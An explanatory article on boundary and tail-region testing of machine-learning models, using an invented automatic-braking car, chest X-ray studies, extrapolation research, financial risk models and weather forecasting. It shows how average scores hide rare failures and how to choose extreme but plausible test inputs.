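# Boundary and tail-region testing of machine-learning models

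## What an average score leaves out

Boundary and tail-region testing examines how machine-learning models handle rare and extreme inputs. These models are programs that take their behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Developers usually judge a model by its test accuracy, the share of unseen examples it gets right, which mostly reflects typical inputs. Boundary testers want to know where the model stops working, how suddenly it stops, and how often real use will involve such inputs. These questions apply to X-ray classifiers, cars that brake by themselves, banks' models of loan losses and chatbots.

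Test accuracy is a weighted average. Suppose the test inputs fall into k conditions. Condition i makes up a share wᵢ of the test set, and the model gets a fraction aᵢ of that condition right. Then

accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

and the weights add up to 1. A condition with a weight of 0.001 can take at most 0.1 percentage points off the score, even if the model fails in it every single time. So a model with 99.5% accuracy may be slightly unreliable everywhere, or it may be useless in one condition that makes up one input in 200. The score is the same.

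### A car that brakes for pedestrians

Take a car that brakes automatically when someone steps into the road. The car is imaginary and all its numbers are invented.

Its detector, a learned model that finds people in camera images, first sees a pedestrian at 60 metres. The system takes 0.5 seconds to react, and in that time a car moving at v metres per second covers 0.5v metres. Then the brakes come on, and the car needs another v²/(2μg) metres to stop. Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s², and μ is the friction between tyre and road, 0.7 when the road is dry and 0.4 when it is wet. The stopping distance is therefore

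d(v) = 0.5v + v²/(2μg)

and the car fails when d(v) exceeds 60. At 15 m/s (54 km/h) it needs about 24 metres on a dry road and 36 on a wet one, so it stops with plenty to spare. Setting d(v) equal to 60 and solving for v gives the speeds at which the margin runs out: about 25.5 m/s (92 km/h) when dry and 19.8 m/s (71 km/h) when wet.

To estimate how often the car goes that fast, we can assume that its speed at the moment of detection follows a normal distribution with mean 15 m/s and standard deviation 3 m/s, that 5% of encounters happen on wet roads, and that nobody slows down for rain. The dry limit is then about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the wet limit is only 1.6 above it.

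| Road | Share of encounters | Car fails above | Chance of failure in an encounter | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 95% | 25.5 m/s | 0.00024 | about 8% |
| Wet | 5% | 19.8 m/s | 0.054 | about 92% |

Overall, the car succeeds in about 99.7% of encounters. In a million encounters it would fail about 2,900 times, and about 2,700 of those failures would happen on wet roads. The overall rate doesn't show this concentration. If engineers removed every dry-road failure, the success rate would rise only from 99.71% to 99.73%. If the brakes never worked on wet roads, the car would still succeed in 95% of encounters.

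The problem is worse if the team tests only on a dry track. Suppose it draws 1,000 encounters at random from the speed distribution. The chance that all 1,000 go well is 0.99976 to the power 1,000, or about 79%. A thousand wet encounters would produce about 54 failures. Even a sample of 1,000 in the natural mix of wet and dry would contain only about 50 wet encounters, with two or three failures among them, so a pattern would be hard to spot.

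### Boundaries, cliffs and the distribution behind a failure rate

A model's **operating region** is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work. In automated driving, the usual term is operational design domain, and its description covers conditions such as weather, geography, time of day and road type. The imaginary car's operating region includes both wet and dry roads.

A **boundary** is the set of inputs at which a model's behaviour changes from one kind to another, usually from acceptable to unacceptable. The car has two boundary points on the speed axis, one for each road surface. If friction varied continuously, the boundary would be a curve. A boundary need not lie at the edge of the operating region. For example, the car fails just above 71 km/h in the rain, which is an ordinary driving situation.

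To calculate a failure rate, a tester needs both the boundary and a **reference distribution**, a stated probability distribution over inputs. In the example, this is the normal distribution of speeds together with the 5% share of wet roads. If the same car moves to a town where 20% of encounters happen in the wet, its boundary stays the same but its failure rate rises from 0.29% to 1.1%, nearly four times as high. The 99.7% score depends on both the car and the place, so a failure rate quoted without its distribution is close to meaningless.

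**Tail risk** is the risk of rare outcomes with large losses, named for the thin ends of a probability distribution. Hitting a pedestrian at speed is one such outcome, but it lowers the success rate no more than a minor error does.

Some boundaries are much more dangerous than others. Nuclear engineers use the term "cliff edge effect", which the safety glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines as severely abnormal conditions that arise when a small deviation in one parameter abruptly moves a facility from one state to another. The machine-learning counterpart is a **cliff**, a boundary where a small change in input causes a large loss of performance.

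Real cars show both mild and abrupt failures. For *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), the American Automobile Association (AAA) drove three model-year 2024 sport utility vehicles at a stationary dummy car on a closed course. At 12, 25 and 35 mph, the vehicles avoided a collision in all 45 runs. At 45 mph, the Jeep Grand Cherokee hit the target in all five runs, but never at more than 5 mph. The Nissan Rogue stopped in time in all five runs at 45 mph, twice with about two inches to spare, but at 55 mph it gave no warning and did not brake. The driver swerved, restarted the car and tried again with the same result, and the testers made no further attempts.

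That looks like a sudden drop in performance, but it is impossible to tell from two runs and a 10 mph gap where the drop lies or how steep it is. The manufacturer could argue that 55 mph is outside the operating region, since AAA describes such systems as designed mainly for speeds between 2 and 50 mph. But a driver who has seen the car stop itself every time before may still expect it to do so on a highway.

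According to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), automatic braking cuts rear-end crashes roughly in half on average, in data covering 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. This average does not conflict with the test-track results. The crash data are the right basis for deciding whether to fit the system to new cars, but anyone deciding whether to rely on it at 55 mph should look at the track results.

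### Rare conditions, failures and attacks

Engineers use "edge case" loosely, and the looseness causes trouble when someone has to turn edge cases into numbers.

Wet roads are rare, but the imaginary car stops in time in about 95% of its wet encounters, so a test set full of rain would consist mostly of successes. Counting the rainy test cases would not show how well the car does in them. The car fails in a wet encounter at 21 m/s, but it also fails in common conditions, as when it meets a pedestrian at 26 m/s on a dry road. A tester has to estimate both how often a condition occurs and how often the model fails within it. The product of the two (0.05 × 0.054 for wet roads) is what the condition adds to the overall failure rate.

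A deliberate attack differs from a hazard like rain because somebody chooses the input. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union's aviation safety agency, includes "evasion" attacks among its security threats. In these attacks, someone searches for small changes to a model's inputs that produce large changes in its outputs. For the braking car, this could be a jacket printed with a pattern that hides its wearer from the detector. After engineers fix that weakness, the attacker can look for a new pattern that works.

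The reference distribution does not help with evasion attacks. The printed jacket has a natural probability of practically zero, but once someone wants to wear it, the probability depends on that person's choice. EASA therefore covers evasion in its information security guidance, under which the applicant identifies threats, applies controls and checks that the controls work. Safety testers and attackers use some of the same search techniques, since both look for small changes with large effects, but a failure found by an attacker's search shows only that the failure exists, not how often it occurs.

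### The argument against testing only by distribution

In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) made the general case against relying on averages. They objected to testing a model only by measuring its error rate on a test set drawn from some distribution, which they said averages over three things at once.

An average score is taken over data points, so failures on common inputs affect it most and failures in the tail affect it least. It also averages over contexts. A stop-sign detector's score doesn't reflect whether a cyclist or pedestrian is also in the picture, though that determines how much a missed sign matters. Finally, it averages over kinds of error, so misclassifying a can on the street lowers a self-driving car's score as much as misclassifying a pedestrian. A system with 99% accuracy may therefore have severe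 vulnerabilities in the remaining 1%.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues think it is a step in the right direction, but not enough, to collect test data that match the place where the model will work. The braking example supports their view. Its 5% share of wet roads is exactly right by construction, but the overall score still doesn't show how the model performs on those roads.

The paper's alternative comes from software engineering, where programmers write unit tests. These are small checks on an isolated piece of code, written by someone who knows what it should do and has thought about how it might go wrong. The paper recommends writing similar tests for models, covering the corner cases of the particular task and assigning a severity to each. It also recommends checking how failures affect different groups of people and testing the model inside the larger system, where the errors of several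 components can compound.

This position paper reports no experiment. The corner-case tests it proposes supply information that the average loses, but a list of passes and failures doesn't show how often each case occurs. The imaginary car fails a test at 21 m/s in the wet whether rain accounts for one encounter in 20 or one in 2,000, and whoever decides whether to sell the car needs to know that frequency.

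### When the better model is worse for most of the images

In the braking example, the average hides a weak spot that covers 5% of encounters. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (NeurIPS, 2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found a case in which an average hid a weak spot covering most of the data.

*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, MIT EECS's own account of the research, reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. The paper itself supports a weaker but still startling claim.

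The researchers trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormal finding. The "first hospital" stands for four public collections of X-rays from different hospital systems. The second is MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 71,433 images from a single other institution. For every model, the researchers measured accuracy on unseen images from the training sources and on images from MIMIC-CXR. The two accuracies were closely correlated, at 0.85 on a scale from −1 to 1. Other groups had seen this pattern many times and named it "accuracy on the line". It suggests that the model that does best on data from its training sources will probably also do best elsewhere.

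Salaudeen and colleagues then searched for images on which the rule fails. Their method, OODSelect (OOD stands for "out of distribution"), gives every new image a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights step by step to lower the correlation, while a penalty keeps the sum of the weights near a chosen number of images. For comparison, the researchers also picked one set of images at random and another set that models most often got wrong.

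| Images selected | Share of the new set | Correlation, OODSelect | Correlation, random images | Correlation, hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 42% | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | 70% | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | 84% | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 71,433 (all) | 100% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The trend can reverse on three quarters of the images and still hold overall if the models differ more on the remaining quarter. Suppose, again with invented figures, that model A is 1 point less accurate than model B on 77% of the images and 10 points more accurate on the other 23%. Its overall lead is 0.23 × 10 − 0.77 × 1, or about 1.5 points. A buyer comparing averages would pick A, even though B is more accurate on most of the images.

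The widely quoted 75% is the largest subset that still met the researchers' threshold for a reversed trend, a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The paper's table gives a correlation of −0.46 for that subset, and a figure gives −0.60. Either value means that models with better scores in their original setting tended to do worse on the subset, but with many exceptions, so the best model did not necessarily come last. On 50,000 images, the ranking was much closer to a full reversal. The paper counts images, whereas the press account refers to patients. A model can also rank below other models on a subset and still be right most of the time.

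With 71,433 images to choose from, a computer might find a subset that reverses any trend, so the researchers chose the images using one group of models and reported the correlations for models that had played no part in the choice. The reversal also survived when the two groups came from different families of architecture, though its strength changed. Image difficulty doesn't explain the reversal, since the hardest images never produced a correlation below −0.44. However, these checks held out models and kept the images the same. They show that new models would do poorly on these X-rays, but don't establish the same for the next 55,000.

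The reversals were smaller in other datasets. The subset made up only 6% of the new images in PACS, a set of drawings and photographs, and about half in a collection of online comments that models sorted into toxic and non-toxic. The paper attributes the reversals to spurious correlations, which are incidental features that make a model more accurate on data like its training data but less accurate on other data.

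Some of the X-ray subset can be described in medical terms. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. Much of the rest has not been described in words, and the researchers doubt that it always can be, because models pick up features that people cannot see. The search also needs correct labels for the new images and hundreds of trained models to compare. A hospital that has bought one model starts with neither, but once it has labelled a sample of its own X-rays, it can at least score the model separately on patients with pleural conditions.

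## Why failures gather near the edge of the operating region

A boundary can lie anywhere in the operating region, but it often lies near the edge, where conditions are rare or extreme. Common reasons for this involve the training data, the sensors or physics, and several can contribute to a single failure.

### Thin data and average loss

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters to reduce its average loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are on the training examples. Rare conditions supply few examples, so they carry little weight in the average. Suppose a pedestrian detector's 100,000 training images include 20 of people crouching at dusk. One possible adjustment would lower the loss by 1 on each of those 20 images and raise it by 0.001 on each of the others. This would cut the total loss by 20 on the dusk images but add about 100 on the rest, so training would avoid the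 adjustment, even though an engineer might gladly accept it.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) examines a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. The model caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of cervical ones, which made up 13% of the cases. Rarity alone doesn't explain this, because the model caught 95.7% of an even rarer type, although that figure is based on only 29 cases.

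The imbalance is far greater in driving. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) use the term **curse of rarity** to mean that dangerous events are so rare, among so many possible driving situations, that most data contain very little information about them. Ordinary cases often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, but the usual methods for rebalancing training data only handle ratios below a thousand to one.

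Liu and Feng's mathematical argument concerns the gradient, which determines how far and in which direction training shifts each parameter. Training estimates the gradient by averaging over a batch of cases. They assume that ordinary cases contribute only noise to this average.

Suppose each ordinary case pushes a parameter by +1 or −1 with equal chance, and one case in 1,000 is critical and always pushes it by +1. The true average push is 0.001. The noise in an average over n cases is about 1/√n, so it takes a million cases to reduce the noise to that size. If engineers could set every ordinary push to zero, the noise would fall to about √(0.001/n), and a thousand cases would be enough. If only one case in a million were critical, it would take a trillion cases with the ordinary pushes and a million without them. In general, if critical cases make up a share ρ of the data, removing the ordinary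 pushes cuts the variance of the estimate by a factor of at least 1/ρ.

That factor depends on pushes from ordinary cases being as large as those from critical cases. Liu and Feng expect this to be roughly true at the start of training, when the parameters are random. Once the model handles ordinary cases well, the pushes from those cases should shrink, so the penalty is probably smaller later in training.

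It is also hard to decide which cases are critical. In an earlier version of the argument, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) point out that the training data must include both crashes and near misses, so that the model learns from failures and successful escapes. Cars produce fewer of both as they improve. Human drivers have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles.

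### What a model does beyond its data

Outside the range of the training data, a model's output depends heavily on the model's form. A decision tree divides the inputs into ranges and predicts one value for each, usually the average target value of the training examples in that range. The outermost range has no outer limit, so the prediction stays constant beyond the data. Ensembles that add or average many trees behave the same way.

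ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network, behave differently. Their units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, so the network's output is made up of straight pieces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the predictions of simple ReLU networks become almost perfectly straight as soon as inputs leave the training range. Straight lines fitted to the predictions outside that range always explained more than 99% of the variation. The researchers also proved that the output of an idealised two-layer network of infinite width approaches a straight line in any direction away from the origin.

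Suppose the braking car uses a learned model to predict its stopping distance on a dry road, and the training data end at 20 m/s. Both models below fit those data perfectly. Above 20 m/s, the network's prediction continues as a straight line with the slope the true curve has at 20 m/s.

| Speed | True stopping distance | Tree ensemble | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 39.1 m | 39.1 m | 39.1 m |
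| 25 m/s | 58.0 m | 39.1 m | 56.2 m |
| 30 m/s | 80.5 m | 39.1 m | 73.2 m |
| Highest speed at which the car stops within 60 m | 25.5 m/s | no limit | 26.1 m/s |

The tree ensemble predicts that the car can stop in time at any speed. The network is off by only 0.6 m/s, but in the dangerous direction.

Stopping distance contains a v² term, and Xu and colleagues' networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, as well as cosines and square roots. The networks did extrapolate linear functions when the training examples covered enough directions. The researchers therefore suggest building the right nonlinear function into the model or its inputs. For the braking car, that would mean supplying v² as an input, so that stopping distance becomes a linear function of the inputs.

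*Why Directly Learning Periodic Trajectories Can Fail* (2026) proves that models that predict oscillations can fail even slightly outside their training range. A model whose output changes slowly with frequency produces almost the same wave just inside and just outside that range. But actual waves at 1.00 and 1.01 cycles per second are half a cycle out of step after 50 seconds, so one is at its peak when the other is at its trough.

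### Ordinary days and crisis days

Financial models also infer extremes from ordinary data. Danielsson explains in *When risk models hallucinate* that a risk figure is the output of a model that works from historical prices, not a measurement like a temperature. The choice of probability curve then determines the model's estimates in the tail.

A share's daily return could be modelled with a normal distribution or with a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails. If both have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, they nearly agree on the loss that would be exceeded on one day in 100, which is 2.3% under the normal distribution and 2.6% under the t distribution. But a loss of more than 5% would occur on one day in about 3.5 million under the normal distribution and one day in about 620 under the t distribution. A few years of ordinary trading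 would contain little or no direct evidence about losses that large.

*The One-in-a-Thousand-Day Problem* (Danielsson, 2024) argues that more data will not settle which curve is right for financial crises, though it might in other cases, such as driving, where more miles would eventually supply the missing crashes. Banks try to make a profit on about 999 days in 1,000, but on the remaining day they try to survive, so they hoard cash and sell what they can, and prices follow different rules. When the investment firm Archegos could not meet its lenders' demands for cash, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs acted almost at once and mostly avoided losses, while Credit Suisse hesitated and lost about $5.5 billion.

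The 999 is a rough figure. Danielsson cites an average of one systemic crisis every 43 years in a typical OECD country, so one day in 1,000 comes to about 16 days of acute crisis over that period. His argument doesn't depend on the exact number. If behaviour changes in a crisis, a model can fit every ordinary day perfectly and still have no basis for its predictions in a crisis. Danielsson (2000) made much the same point before the 2008 crash. In *The Emperor has no Clothes*, he argued that market data depend on how people in the market behave, so statistics from stable times offer little guidance in a crisis.

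### Clues that stop working

A clue that works for most inputs can also be missing from the cases that matter most. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random image with a collapsed lung above a random image without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

The model scored 0.87 overall. When a radiologist reviewed its misses, many were images without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The model scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the tube was an excellent clue for most of the data. But a drain shows only that treatment has begun, and the model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives are in danger.

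Xu and colleagues relate this kind of failure to combinations missing from the training data. If every camel in the training images stands in a desert, nothing in the data separates the animal from the sand, and the model may fail on an image of a camel on grass.

### Readings that hit a ceiling

A typical camera stores brightness as a number from 0 to 255 and records 255 for everything above its limit. In low sun, a pale coat and the road behind it may both be recorded as 255. If so, no detector can recover the wearer's outline from that image.

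Software also limits what reaches the model. If a lender's system caps the ratio of debt to income at 60%, the model receives the same value for applicants at 60% and 200%. If a chatbot cuts off documents after a fixed number of words, an instruction on the last page stops working once the document is long enough to push it past the cutoff. Engineers can look up most of these limits, so the boundaries are easy to find.

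### Mild extremes together

Conditions that are harmless separately can cause a failure together. Suppose the braking car is driving at 18 m/s, one standard deviation above its mean speed, on a wet road, with a dirty windscreen that shortens the detector's range from 60 metres to 48. The car needs 50.3 metres to stop, so it crashes at about 4.2 m/s (15 km/h). It would stop in time if the windscreen were clean, the road were dry, or it were driving at its mean speed of 15 m/s.

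How often these conditions combine to cause a failure depends on whether they occur independently. With a range of 48 metres on a wet road, the car fails above 17.5 m/s, a speed it exceeds in about 20% of encounters. If the road is wet in 5% of encounters and the windscreen is dirty in 5% regardless of the weather, the car fails in one encounter in 2,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2). If rain always dirties the windscreen, the car fails in one encounter in 100 (0.05 × 0.2).

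*Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China*, which covers 2015 to 2025, provides some evidence from real roads. It found two or more contributing factors in about 20% of the crashes. However, news reports are a poor sample, and reporters may leave out less obvious factors.

### A margin that runs out

A system can also fail at the edge of its operating region even when its data and model have no faults. On a dry road, the braking car stops with 36 metres to spare at 15 m/s and with 2 metres to spare at 25 m/s. Nobody gets hurt in either case, so a record of collisions wouldn't show that the margin had almost gone at the higher speed.

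To find out what happens when the margin is used up, we can calculate the speed u at which the car hits the pedestrian. After the reaction time the car has 60 − 0.5v metres left, and braking over x metres reduces the square of its speed by 2μgx. So

u² = v² − 2μg(60 − 0.5v)

If v₀ is the speed at the boundary, where u is zero, the right-hand side factorises:

u² = (v − v₀)(v + v₀ + μg)

Just above the boundary, the second bracket barely changes. On a dry road it is about 58, so the impact speed is roughly √58, or 7.6, times the square root of the excess speed.

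| Speed above the dry-road limit | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 0.01 m/s | 0.8 m/s (3 km/h) |
| 0.1 m/s | 2.4 m/s (9 km/h) |
| 1 m/s | 7.7 m/s (28 km/h) |
| 2 m/s | 10.9 m/s (39 km/h) |

The first 0.1 m/s of excess speed adds 2.4 m/s to the impact speed, while an increase from 1.0 to 1.1 m/s of excess adds less than 0.4. The curve is steepest at the boundary because a braking car loses the most speed per metre just before it stops. A car with 0.1 m/s of excess speed is 42 centimetres short of the distance it needs to stop, so it is still moving at 2.4 m/s on impact.

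So the outcome can change abruptly even in a smooth system. Tyre friction, reaction time and braking force are the same on both sides of 25.5 m/s. The network that put the limit at 26.1 m/s was wrong by only 0.6 m/s, but a car that relied on it could hit someone at 6.1 m/s (22 km/h). By the same formula, the Jeep in AAA's tests that hit the dummy at no more than 5 mph needed less than 40 centimetres more to stop, if it braked as hard as the imaginary car does on a dry road.

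Most failures happen just past the boundary, because higher speeds quickly become rarer. Half of the car's wet-road failures exceed the limit by less than 1 m/s. At 1 m/s over the wet limit, the impact speed is already 6.7 m/s (24 km/h), so these failures are not all minor.

### Does error grow with distance from the data?

In *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited* (2025), a model trained to tell odd numbers from even ones got 80% right between 10,001 and 20,000, just beyond its training range. Its accuracy fell to 72% and then 66% over the next two ranges, and to 60% between 100,001 and 1,000,000. Guessing would give 50%. New models trained on numbers of a given length scored between 78% and 88% at that length, so the original model failed because it had learned from smaller numbers, not because larger numbers are harder in themselves.

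Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, listed millions of short arithmetic programs and placed them in a space where programs with similar structure lie close together. They trained models to write programs from the inner 80% of this space and tested them on the outer 20%, where performance dropped by more than 30%.

The decline can also be small. *In-Context Learning for Multi-Fidelity Multiscale Model Closure and Cross-Operator Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes a model that turns coarse physics simulations into fine ones. Its error rose only from 3.66% to 4.39% when one physical parameter left the training range, and most of the increase came from values below that range. However, the model received five worked examples from each new case, and these supplied much of the information it needed. When the researchers replaced the fine solutions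 in the examples with ones from a different case, the error rose to more than 11%.

*Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (Raginsky and Recht, 2026) bounds a model's error on new data using its error on old data and a term that measures how close the two sets are. A bound of this kind permits large errors far from the data but doesn't require them. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), the data follow a repeating pattern, so the training examples determine the answers to some distant questions. Those questions lie farther from the data on average than the ones the examples leave open, so a filter that rejected distant inputs would throw out the answerable questions first.

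The sharpest dispute is over weather forecasting. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with a leading physics-based model. The AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind, and their errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that such models have limited ability to extrapolate.

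Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reply that the same pattern would appear with a perfect forecaster. The AI models in question each give a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose each day's temperature follows a normal distribution with mean 38 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and the forecaster correctly predicts the mean. On days that turn out hotter than 40 °C, the forecast is about 3 °C too low on average. On days hotter than 42 °C, it is 4.7 °C too low. The error grows because we have picked days further from the average, not because the forecaster has become worse at extrapolating.

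For a fairer test, Van Velthoven and colleagues compared ensembles, which give a range of forecasts, and scored them on all days so that false alarms also counted. For heat two days ahead, four AI ensembles beat the physics-based ensemble by 18% to 34% at the old record and by 55% to 62% at two standard deviations beyond it. Results for wind were mixed. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that 39% to 45% of record temperatures were above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with only 9% to 21% for two AI ensembles.

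This seriously weakens the claim that AI forecasts must break down beyond the record, at least for heat, but it doesn't show that they are reliable there. Only 28 readings in Van Velthoven and colleagues' data passed the most extreme heat threshold, and on those readings one of the AI ensembles was 18% worse than the physics-based one. The AI ensemble's better overall score came from fewer false alarms. Even when a reading breaks a local record, the training data of a global model may include similar weather from elsewhere.

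### Failures in the middle of the data

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term **hidden stratification** for data that contain unrecognised subgroups on which a model may do much worse than its overall score suggests. The collapsed lungs without drains are one such subgroup. They form a minority, but a weak subgroup can also be common. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases, more than any other subgroup examined, yet the model's AUC on it was 0.76, compared with 0.91 overall. The model's AUC was 0.98 on cases with metal hardware such as screws and plates, which made up only 11% of the abnormal cases.

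Bad labels are a likely reason for the model's failure on joint disease. The original labels marked only 60% of the joint-disease cases as abnormal, so the model learned from many examples in which the disease was labeled normal. The signs are also faint, whereas metal is hard to miss. More images labeled the same way would probably not have helped much. The researchers add that this failure is unlikely to harm patients, since the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected, but the same mechanism could affect a condition that is. The X-ray study by Salaudeen and colleagues likewise found its reversed trend in most of the images.

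Such subgroups are hard to find by looking for unusual inputs. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), slight differences in how a hospital takes its images can degrade a model's performance without triggering alarms based on distance from the training data.

Adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs used in evasion attacks, also lie close to ordinary ones. Suppose a model multiplies each of 50,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If we raise or lower every pixel by 0.01 at random, the changes mostly cancel and the total moves by about 0.02. If we give each change the same sign as its pixel's weight, the total moves by 5. An ordinary photograph can therefore be far from the boundary in almost every direction and very close to it in one. Random changes will hardly ever fall in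 that direction, but an attacker can calculate it.

The generalisation that failures gather near the edge is most dependable where a physical quantity such as speed uses up a margin. It is less dependable where a model has to continue a pattern beyond its data, because the result depends on the model's form and on what other information it has. It does not help locate failures involving mislabelled subgroups or deliberate attacks. A team that tested only extreme conditions would find the braking car's wet-road limit, but it could easily miss a disease present in 43% of the abnormal X-rays.

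## Choosing test inputs that are extreme but plausible

Useful test inputs are extreme enough to reach the boundary but could still occur on a real road. Putting a pedestrian five metres in front of the braking car when it is travelling at 100 km/h would make it fail, but no car could stop in that distance, so engineers would learn nothing about their detector or their brakes. A tester who sticks to typical speeds may never reach the boundary, because on a wet road the car never fails below 19.8 m/s, and about 95% of encounters happen at lower speeds.

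### Decisions to make before the first test

The first step is to list the conditions that affect the outcome and give each one a range. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses in the rain". A logical scenario gives each parameter a range and a distribution, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value. For the braking car, the parameters include the speed, the friction and the distance at which the detector first sees the pedestrian.

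Next, the tester marks combinations that cannot occur, such as direct glare from the sun after sunset. This list should be short, with a reason for every entry, because a combination missing from the data set may be possible but unrecorded. For example, a burst water main can produce a wet road under a clear sky. Snow doesn't belong on the list either, even if the makers exclude it from the operating region, because it can still fall on the car. The tester should check whether the system then warns the driver.

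The tester then states a reference distribution, preferably one based on measurements. Sometimes no distribution can be defended. For example, a bank can't say how likely a run on its deposits is next year, and a company that hasn't launched its chatbot doesn't know what people will type into it. In these cases the tester can write a fixed set of scenarios and report the result of each. Three failures in 20 scenarios don't mean the model will fail 15% of the time in use, because the tester chose the scenarios.

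The last step is to define the **severity score**, which measures how bad an outcome is or how close it came to failure, and the **failure threshold**, the score beyond which a test counts as a failure. For the braking car, the score could be the speed at which it hits the pedestrian, with a threshold of zero. A score that also covers safe stops, such as the stopping distance minus the distance available, is more informative because it distinguishes a comfortable stop from a near miss.

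The team should make both choices before testing. Suppose it decides, after seeing the wet-road results, that impacts below 5 m/s (18 km/h) are minor. The car then counts as failing only above 20.4 m/s, and its failure rate on wet roads drops from 5.4% to 3.6%, even though the car hasn't changed.

### Two ordinary values, one extreme pair

Checking each variable's range separately is not enough, because two ordinary values can form a very unusual pair. For this calculation only, we assume that the sighting distance, at which the detector first detects a pedestrian, has a mean of 60 metres and a standard deviation of 6 metres across encounters. We also assume that speed and sighting distance follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. The correlation is positive because people drive faster on open roads, where they can also see further.

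Let z₁ and z₂ be the number of standard deviations by which the speed and the distance differ from their means, and let ρ be the correlation. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the pair is:

m² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

If speed and sighting distance are jointly normal, a fraction e^(−m²/2) of all pairs is more unusual than this one. The two pairs below have the same speed, and their sighting distances are equally far from the mean.

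| Speed | Sighting distance | m² | Share of encounters that are more unusual | Result on a wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 m/s | 69 m | 2.5 | 29% | stops with 10.8 m to spare |
| 19.5 m/s | 51 m | 22.5 | 0.0013%, or one in 77,000 | needs 7.2 m more |

About one encounter in 15 is faster than 19.5 m/s, and about one in 15 has a sighting distance below 51 metres, but the two hardly ever occur together. A tester who checked each value only against its own range would accept both without noticing this.

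The tester can also use the formula to separate plausible pairs from implausible ones. If the cutoff is one encounter in a million, m² can be as high as 27.6, so the second pair is extreme but plausible. A speed of 21 m/s with a sighting distance of 48 metres has an m² of 40, which makes the pair implausible, although each value is only two standard deviations from its mean.

Correlation lowers the failure rate here, although it raised the rate in the earlier example of rain and a dirty windscreen. With a correlation of 0.8, the car fails in about 1.6% of wet encounters. Treating the two variables as independent, with the same means and standard deviations, gives 6.6%. However, a correlation measured on ordinary days may not hold in the conditions that matter most. In fog, for example, drivers may not slow down enough to make up for the shorter view.

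### Failures that better driving could have avoided

A limit based on physics is firmer than one based on probability. On a wet road, with a pedestrian 60 metres away, a car that reacted instantly could stop from any speed up to √(2μg × 60), or 21.7 m/s. The imaginary car takes half a second to react, so it fails above 19.8 m/s. About three quarters of its wet-road failures occur between those two speeds, and these are the failures that engineers could remove by making the car react faster.

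Above 21.7 m/s, braking cannot prevent the collision once the pedestrian is in view. A system that also controls its own speed should have slowed down earlier, so a test of such a system has to start early enough to let it do so.

*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates driving tests in a similar band, where a crash is avoidable but the system under test still crashes. In a simulator, a program learns by trial and error to control another vehicle so that it causes trouble for the car under test. At every moment, the training uses a learned estimate of collision risk and a measure of physical feasibility, σ. The calculation of σ starts from the safe distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's formal model of safe driving, then removes the allowance for reaction time and adds credit for steering. A negative σ means that no combination of braking and steering can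 prevent the crash.

Training raises the risk while trying to keep σ above a threshold, ε. If σ falls below ε, or is about to, training switches from raising the risk to restoring feasibility. The researchers raised and lowered ε during training, and collisions became rarer as this required margin grew.

| Required margin ε | Share of training runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 37.6% |
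| 0.1 to 0.2 | 25.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 10.7% |
| 0.3 to 0.35 | 7.0% |
| 0.35 | 0% |

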